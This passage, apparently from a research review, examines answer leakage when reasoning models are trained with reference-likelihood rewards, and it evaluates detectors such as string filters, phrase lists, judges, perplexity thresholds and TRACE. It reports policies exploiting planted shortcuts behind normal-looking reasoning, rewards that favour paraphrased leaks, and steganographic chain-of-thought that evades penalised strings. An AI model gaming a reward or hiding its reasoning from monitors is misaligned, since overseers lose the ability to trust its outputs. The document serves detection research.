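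### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues measured harm from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce every token of the answer-conditioned text. Likelihood-reward methods use such text in other ways.

| Method | What the model writes with y* in its prompt | How it affects training |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | reasoning for failed questions | the model learns to reproduce it |
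| TRICE | a starting reasoning for each question | the model can learn from it until a correct blind one replaces it |
| GeneralThinker | nothing | the informed model adjusts the credit for blind tokens |
| P2S | model solutions | blind reasoning earns credit for making them probable |
| RAVR | reasoning scored by likelihood | a KL term pulls blind reasoning towards it |

*RAVR* is the closest of these to reinforcement learning on answer-conditioned reasoning. It rewards such reasoning for making y* more probable than blind reasoning does on average, and sets negative rewards to zero. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* calls this design highly susceptible to answer leakage because of its KL term. That criticism is based on an argument about the design, and a comparison like the one with 935 problems would be stronger evidence.

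Reinforcement learning could make the damage larger or smaller. Supervised training copies a fixed set of texts, whereas a likelihood reward keeps reinforcing the highest-scoring ones, so a model that occasionally states the answer early might come to do so consistently. On the other hand, a policy might learn to state the answer only when its prompt contains one, just as the model in the work by Penaloza and colleagues mentioned a hint only in attempts where it had been given one.

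Some indirect evidence comes from self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information grades each token written by a student without it, much as in *GeneralThinker*. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the informed copy's prompt with a wrong one. The copy adopted the wrong answer four to five times as often as a teacher that had a trained prompt instead of an answer. Students of the informed copy gained 0.3 points in mathematics, compared with 8.1 for students of the other teacher. This suggests that an answer-conditioned grader can give poor feedback even when the student writes every token itself.

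There is less agreement on which kind of information does the most harm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* ranks the final answer alone as the riskiest, while *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites a finding that a full solution harms reasoning models more. The second paper also reports that informed graders penalise the tokens a student uses to reconsider its approach, which a model needs to do when it doesn't know the answer.

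None of these works uses a likelihood reward to repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison. That would mean training two policies on the same problems with the reward p(y*|x,z), one with y* in its prompt and one without, then testing both on new problems without showing them the answers.

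## String-match filters, what they miss, and the alternatives

The simplest defence against answer leakage is a string-match filter, which searches the reasoning z for the reference answer y*, or for telltale phrases such as "the hint says", and rejects or penalises any reasoning that contains a match. It takes almost no compute and needs no second model. Developers can apply it to a finished dataset, where it only removes examples, or include it in the reward, where it also changes what the policy learns to write.

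### False alarms and misses

A filter that searches for y* rejects both reasoning that merely states the answer and sound derivations that end by stating it. Short answers also match by chance. If the question asked how many minutes past three the train arrives, the answer would be 25, but "25" would also appear in the first step of the derivation as the number of minutes left before three o'clock. The problem is worse for multiple-choice answers such as "B", because reasoning that compares the options has to name them all.

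A string-match filter misses paraphrases and hints, as well as answers written in another notation or split across the reasoning. Loosening the match catches more of these leaks but also causes more false alarms.

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model reading another model's reasoning depends on the stated conclusion. Three stronger models wrote reasoning without seeing the answer, and four weaker models received growing portions of it in ten steps. In one condition the weaker model had to answer immediately, which is roughly the scorer's position. The paper uses "leakage" for the point where the reasoning first states the correct answer, although here that is an ordinary conclusion. For AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, it finds this point by searching for the answer as a free-standing number. When the stronger model was right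 and the weaker model also answered correctly at some step, the weaker model's first correct answer came at or after that point in 94.5% of cases.

The figure may be a little high, since a chance match would place the statement too early. The readers were also small, and a stronger scorer might complete the last step itself. Still, a filter on problems like these would probably reject most of the reasoning that makes y* probable, including sound reasoning.

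On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, a search for the whole answer would make the opposite error and miss reasoning that gives away most of the answer piece by piece. Each solution is a table that assigns attributes to houses. In 40.1% of cases, the reader first answered correctly before the reasoning had stated the complete table. On average, 82.8% of the table's cells had appeared by the first correct answer.

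### Eight samples with a filter in the reward

Suppose the policy generates eight reasoning traces about the train. Three work out the correct time and state it as "15:25", one gives the correct time in other words, and four reach a wrong time. The filter sets the reward to 0 for any trace that contains "15:25". The rewards below are invented, and the advantages are calculated from them with GRPO's formula.

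| Reasoning | Number | Reward without filter | Advantage without filter | Reward with filter | Advantage with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, states "15:25" | 3 | 0.98 | +1.04 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Correct, in other words | 1 | 0.90 | +0.87 | 0.90 | +2.64 |
| Wrong time | 4 | 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.05 | −0.30 |

The filter roughly triples the paraphrase's advantage, to +2.64, and makes an honest statement of the right answer score lower than an error. The paraphrase would get the same advantage without any derivation.

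The update is even less helpful before any paraphrase appears. If four honest statements score 0 and four errors score 0.05, their advantages are −1 and +1 respectively, so training favours the wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates a difference of only 0.05. Skipping groups with little variation in reward, as RLPR does, would avoid this case.

Milder versions of the filter do less damage. If a match reduces the reward by 0.5 instead of removing it entirely, the honest statements get +0.55, the paraphrase +1.96 and the errors −0.90. If the program leaves the flagged reasonings out of the group, they have no effect on the update, and the paraphrase gets +2.00 and each error −0.50. The paraphrase still gets the highest value in both versions.

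The program could also delete the matched text before scoring. A derivation without its final "15:25" still contains the steps, so the scorer might give y* a probability of 0.9. A bare statement of the answer would be reduced to "The answer is", and the probability would fall back to the 0.4 that the question alone supports. Deletion can thus separate a derivation from a bare statement, which a penalty on matches can't do. Yu and colleagues' sufficiency score works similarly, with a stronger model as the reader. But a bare paraphrase of the answer would survive the deletion and keep its reward.

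### Lists of telltale phrases

Searching for phrases that refer to a hidden source avoids penalising honest conclusions. *Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 such phrases, including "from the hint" and "given answer". Its method, released that November, constructs reasoning for problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts. A copy of the model continues a failed attempt after reading a diagnosis of it, which was written with access to the reference solution. The program blocks any token that the model would give a probability of 0.02 or less without the diagnosis. Like the KL penalty on Sakana AI's teacher, this keeps the text close to what an uninformed model might write.

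The resulting reasonings averaged 0.015 matches each, compared with 22 to 39 for four competing methods. Almost all of the 0.015 came from a model judge rather than the phrase list. The judge checked every use of the words "hint" and "reference" and found nine leaks the list had missed among 588 reasonings, or 0.015 per reasoning. It checked only the researchers' own method, so the same check could only have raised the competing methods' counts. The judge would also have missed any leak that used neither word.

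The same work shows that searching the reasoning for the answer would have revealed little, because correct reasoning contains the answer whether or not the model had help. In a comparison where both versions received the same diagnoses, blocking the improbable tokens cut the phrase count from 25.44 to 0.02 per reasoning trace. On the problems both versions solved, the overlap between the reasoning and the reference answer barely changed, from 85.0% to 84.5%.

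Phrase lists raise false alarms too. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), on teaching models to turn literature into research ideas, searched outputs for phrases such as "the rubric says" and also inspected 50 outputs from each prompting strategy by hand. Every output leaked without protection. Once protection was added, the remaining matches were mostly false alarms, and the true leakage rate was at most about 2% for five of the six strategies.

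### Model judges

A language model can recognise a reworded answer. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives a judge a short hint for a mathematics problem, along with the correct answer, and tells it to flag any value or expression in the hint that is equivalent to the answer. The judge is supposed to pass methods, reformulations and partial set-ups. Cheng and colleagues use a judge for logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions, where exact matching is unreliable. Their judge flags only a complete answer in one continuous statement, and ignores hints and statements that only narrow down the possible answers. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions on each of the two benchmarks and agreed with all of them.

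This agreement shows that a judge can apply a narrow definition reliably. The definition excludes hints. It still includes conclusions reached by sound reasoning, because neither judge has to decide whether the text derives the answer.

Judges give less consistent results when asked directly how far the answer seemed to drive the reasoning. Peng and colleagues had two models rate this after reading the reasoning together with the answer it was written for. They compared ordinary answer-conditioned reasoning with reasoning written under an instruction to withhold the answer until the end. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the second kind slightly more answer-driven (3.59 against 3.56), and GPT-5.4 rated it slightly less so (4.38 against 4.48). With 500 examples per method, neither difference is clearly larger than chance. The judges can detect larger differences, since both gave much lower ratings (2.70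 and 3.04) to reasoning from a model that Peng and colleagues had trained to plan abstractly first.

### A sharp drop in perplexity

A judge that writes out its verdict is slow to run at every training step. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, released in April 2026, replace it with a single likelihood computation. Their policy, in a system called ReQueR, rewrites a question more clearly, and a frozen model answers the new version. The policy doesn't see y*, but it can solve the problem itself and slip its answer into the rewritten question. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, minus 1 if

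perplexity(y*|x) / perplexity(y*|x′) > 5

where x is the original question and x′ the rewritten one.

To choose the threshold, the researchers inserted answers into some rewritten questions and left others clean. A threshold of 1.5 caught 96% of the inserted leaks, but 17% of its alarms were false. At 10, 2% of alarms were false, but the test missed half of the leaks. A threshold of 5 gave the best balance and caught about 87% of the leaks.

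The test can catch answers that a string search would miss. For a problem asking how many roots an equation has, where the answer is 7, the researchers tried three versions that gave the answer as an arithmetic expression, as a word, and at the end of a one-line argument. The perplexity ratios were 17.5, 32.6 and 19.6, all far above 5. The researchers call all three versions paraphrases, but the last contains the digit 7 and a short derivation of it. Including that derivation in a rewritten question is still a leak, because the policy was supposed to clarify the problem and leave the solving to the other model, whereas training is meant to produce such derivations in a piece of reasoning.

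The perplexity test suits a rewritten question because a good rewrite shouldn't make the answer much easier to predict. Good reasoning should, and a reference-likelihood reward pays for exactly that. When y* is a single token, its perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so the test applied to reasoning becomes

p(y*|x,z) / p(y*|x) > 5

If the scorer gives y* a probability of 0.01 from the question alone, any reasoning that raises that probability above 0.05 triggers the penalty, whether the reasoning derives the answer or only states it. The test would therefore penalise reasoning mainly on hard questions, where reasoning helps most. Peng and colleagues, who use a related measure, accept that valid reasoning makes the answer more predictable and treat only a disproportionate rise as a warning sign.

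The formula also implies some misses, which apply to rewritten questions as well:

- **Answers that are already likely.** If the scorer gives "15:25" a probability of 0.4 from the question, the ratio can't exceed 2.5. On a four-option question where the scorer starts at chance, it can't exceed 4. No leak can reach the threshold in either case.
- **Long answers.** Perplexity averages over tokens. If a leak raises one decisive token of a 50-token answer from a probability of 0.001 to 1 and changes nothing else, the ratio is only 1.15.

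ReQueR's reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so these cases probably mattered little there.

### Cutting the reasoning short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, October 2025) introduces TRACE, which tests how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and averages the reward over several sampled answers (five in mathematics). The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning kept. A policy that relies on a shortcut tends to earn the reward early, so it gets a high score.

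The researchers planted shortcuts in the training environment. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. Policies learned to exploit these shortcuts while writing reasoning that looked normal. TRACE counts a response as cheating if its score exceeds the policy's average before training.

When the answer was planted in the prompt, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 on mathematics for a 3-billion-parameter policy, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1.

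TRACE's score depends on where the leak appears in the reasoning, not on its wording, so an early paraphrase raises the score as much as an early verbatim leak. The table applies the same idea to a likelihood reward, using invented probabilities of y* after each portion of the reasoning.

| Reasoning | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer at the start | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
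| Derives it step by step | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| General remarks, then the answer in the last line | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

The late leak scores lower than the derivation, so by this measure it involves the most reasoning. The answer-position filter that Lee and colleagues tried also misses late leaks.

A model that reasons honestly can also get a high score if it finds the answer quickly and then keeps checking it, because it earns the reward early. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this with questions known to contain no shortcut. They also found that policies rely less on their reasoning when they train on closed questions such as multiple choice, probably because they can guess among the options. The threshold assumes that the policy didn't already cheat before training. The method also works only if there is some reasoning to cut, and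 the researchers had to leave out one small model that learned to skip reasoning entirely.

If the policy is answer-conditioned, like Sakana AI's teacher, a model without y* would have to answer at each cut. The teacher has y* in its prompt, so it could answer correctly at every cut regardless of whether its explanation was sound.

### Measures from explanation research

Researchers who evaluate written explanations ran into the same problem earlier. *RORA* starts from a standard measure of how informative an explanation is, which is how much it reduces a model's uncertainty about the label beyond what the input already provides. With x as the input, z as the explanation and y* as the label, that is the average of

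log p(y*|x,z) − log p(y*|x)

This is a log-probability reward with the no-reasoning baseline subtracted. In February 2024, more than a year before VeriFree, *RORA* pointed out that a bad explanation can score very high on this reward by restating the label.

The older remedy, leakage-adjusted simulatability (Hase et al., 2020), gives the leaking and non-leaking groups of explanations equal weight. Suppose explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 38 points in the leaking group and by 5 in the other. The adjusted benefit is 21.5 points, regardless of the groups' sizes. If 90% of the explanations leak, the unadjusted benefit is 34.7 points.

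They also suggested measuring leakage continuously, as the probability of the output given only the explanation. BOW rewards the same quantity, p(y*|z), apart from its breadth penalty and temperature setting. A high value can be a warning in one setting and a goal in the other because it shows only that the text makes the answer predictable, not whether it does so through reasoning or by stating the answer.

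*RORA* objects that leakage can be too common for averaging over groups to offset. Its method identifies the part of the explanation that leaks and trains the evaluating model not to rely on it. Applied to a likelihood reward, this would change the scorer and let the policy state its conclusion without a penalty. But the scorer would need retraining as the policy's wording changed, and someone would still have to decide whether the last line of a derivation counts as a leak.

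The explanation-only test remains useful for hints, although ordinary reasoning would fail it whenever it stated its conclusion. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a model that sees the correct answer to generate hints for questions about images. To check for leaks, it trains probes to pick the answer from the hint and four options, without the image or the question. The probes never did significantly better with the hint than with the options alone. This is better evidence against disguised answers than a string search would be, because a trained probe can adapt to unusual wording.

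### Planted leaks and learned leaks

The evidence for these detectors comes from text with quite different origins.

| Evidence | Where the leaks came from |
|---|---|
| Threshold test by Zhou, Cheng and colleagues | The researchers inserted answers into rewritten questions |
| Phrase counts by Wu and colleagues | Models wrote with help from the solution, without training against the phrase list |
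| Prefix tests by Cheng and colleagues | Blind reasoning reached its own conclusion |
| TRACE tests by Wang and colleagues | The researchers planted shortcuts, and policies learned to use them |
| ReQueR trained without its penalty | The policy probably learned to leak |

The last case is the closest to a leak that training produced by itself. Without the perplexity penalty, ReQueR's accuracy on validation questions rose quickly and later declined, which Zhou, Cheng and colleagues interpret as the policy learning to put answers into its questions. They don't report how many rewritten questions contained answers, so the evidence is indirect. Across three answering models, accuracy without the penalty was only 0.6 to 1.9 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.6 to 2.2 points lower on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems.

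A detector that catches a fixed set of planted leaks may still fail as part of a reward, because training reinforces any high-scoring text the detector doesn't flag. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that policies switched to substitutes when the reward penalised listed strings, though the experiments used toy tasks and no likelihood reward.

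No published run seems to show that adding a string-match filter to a reference-likelihood reward causes a policy to move from stated answers to paraphrases. The eight-sample calculation gives a reason to expect this, but only if the policy already writes paraphrases sometimes, since the update can reinforce only what the policy samples. Other work that trained against a detector doesn't settle the question. Penaloza and colleagues' penalty on words such as "hint" reduced their use only modestly, and the ReQueR paper doesn't report whether the leaks that survived its penalty changed form. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores would produce cheating that appears only once the reasoning is complete, but they didn't test this. A direct test would be to train the same policy with and without a filter, then count the paraphrased answers in both runs using a judge that plays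 no part in the reward.
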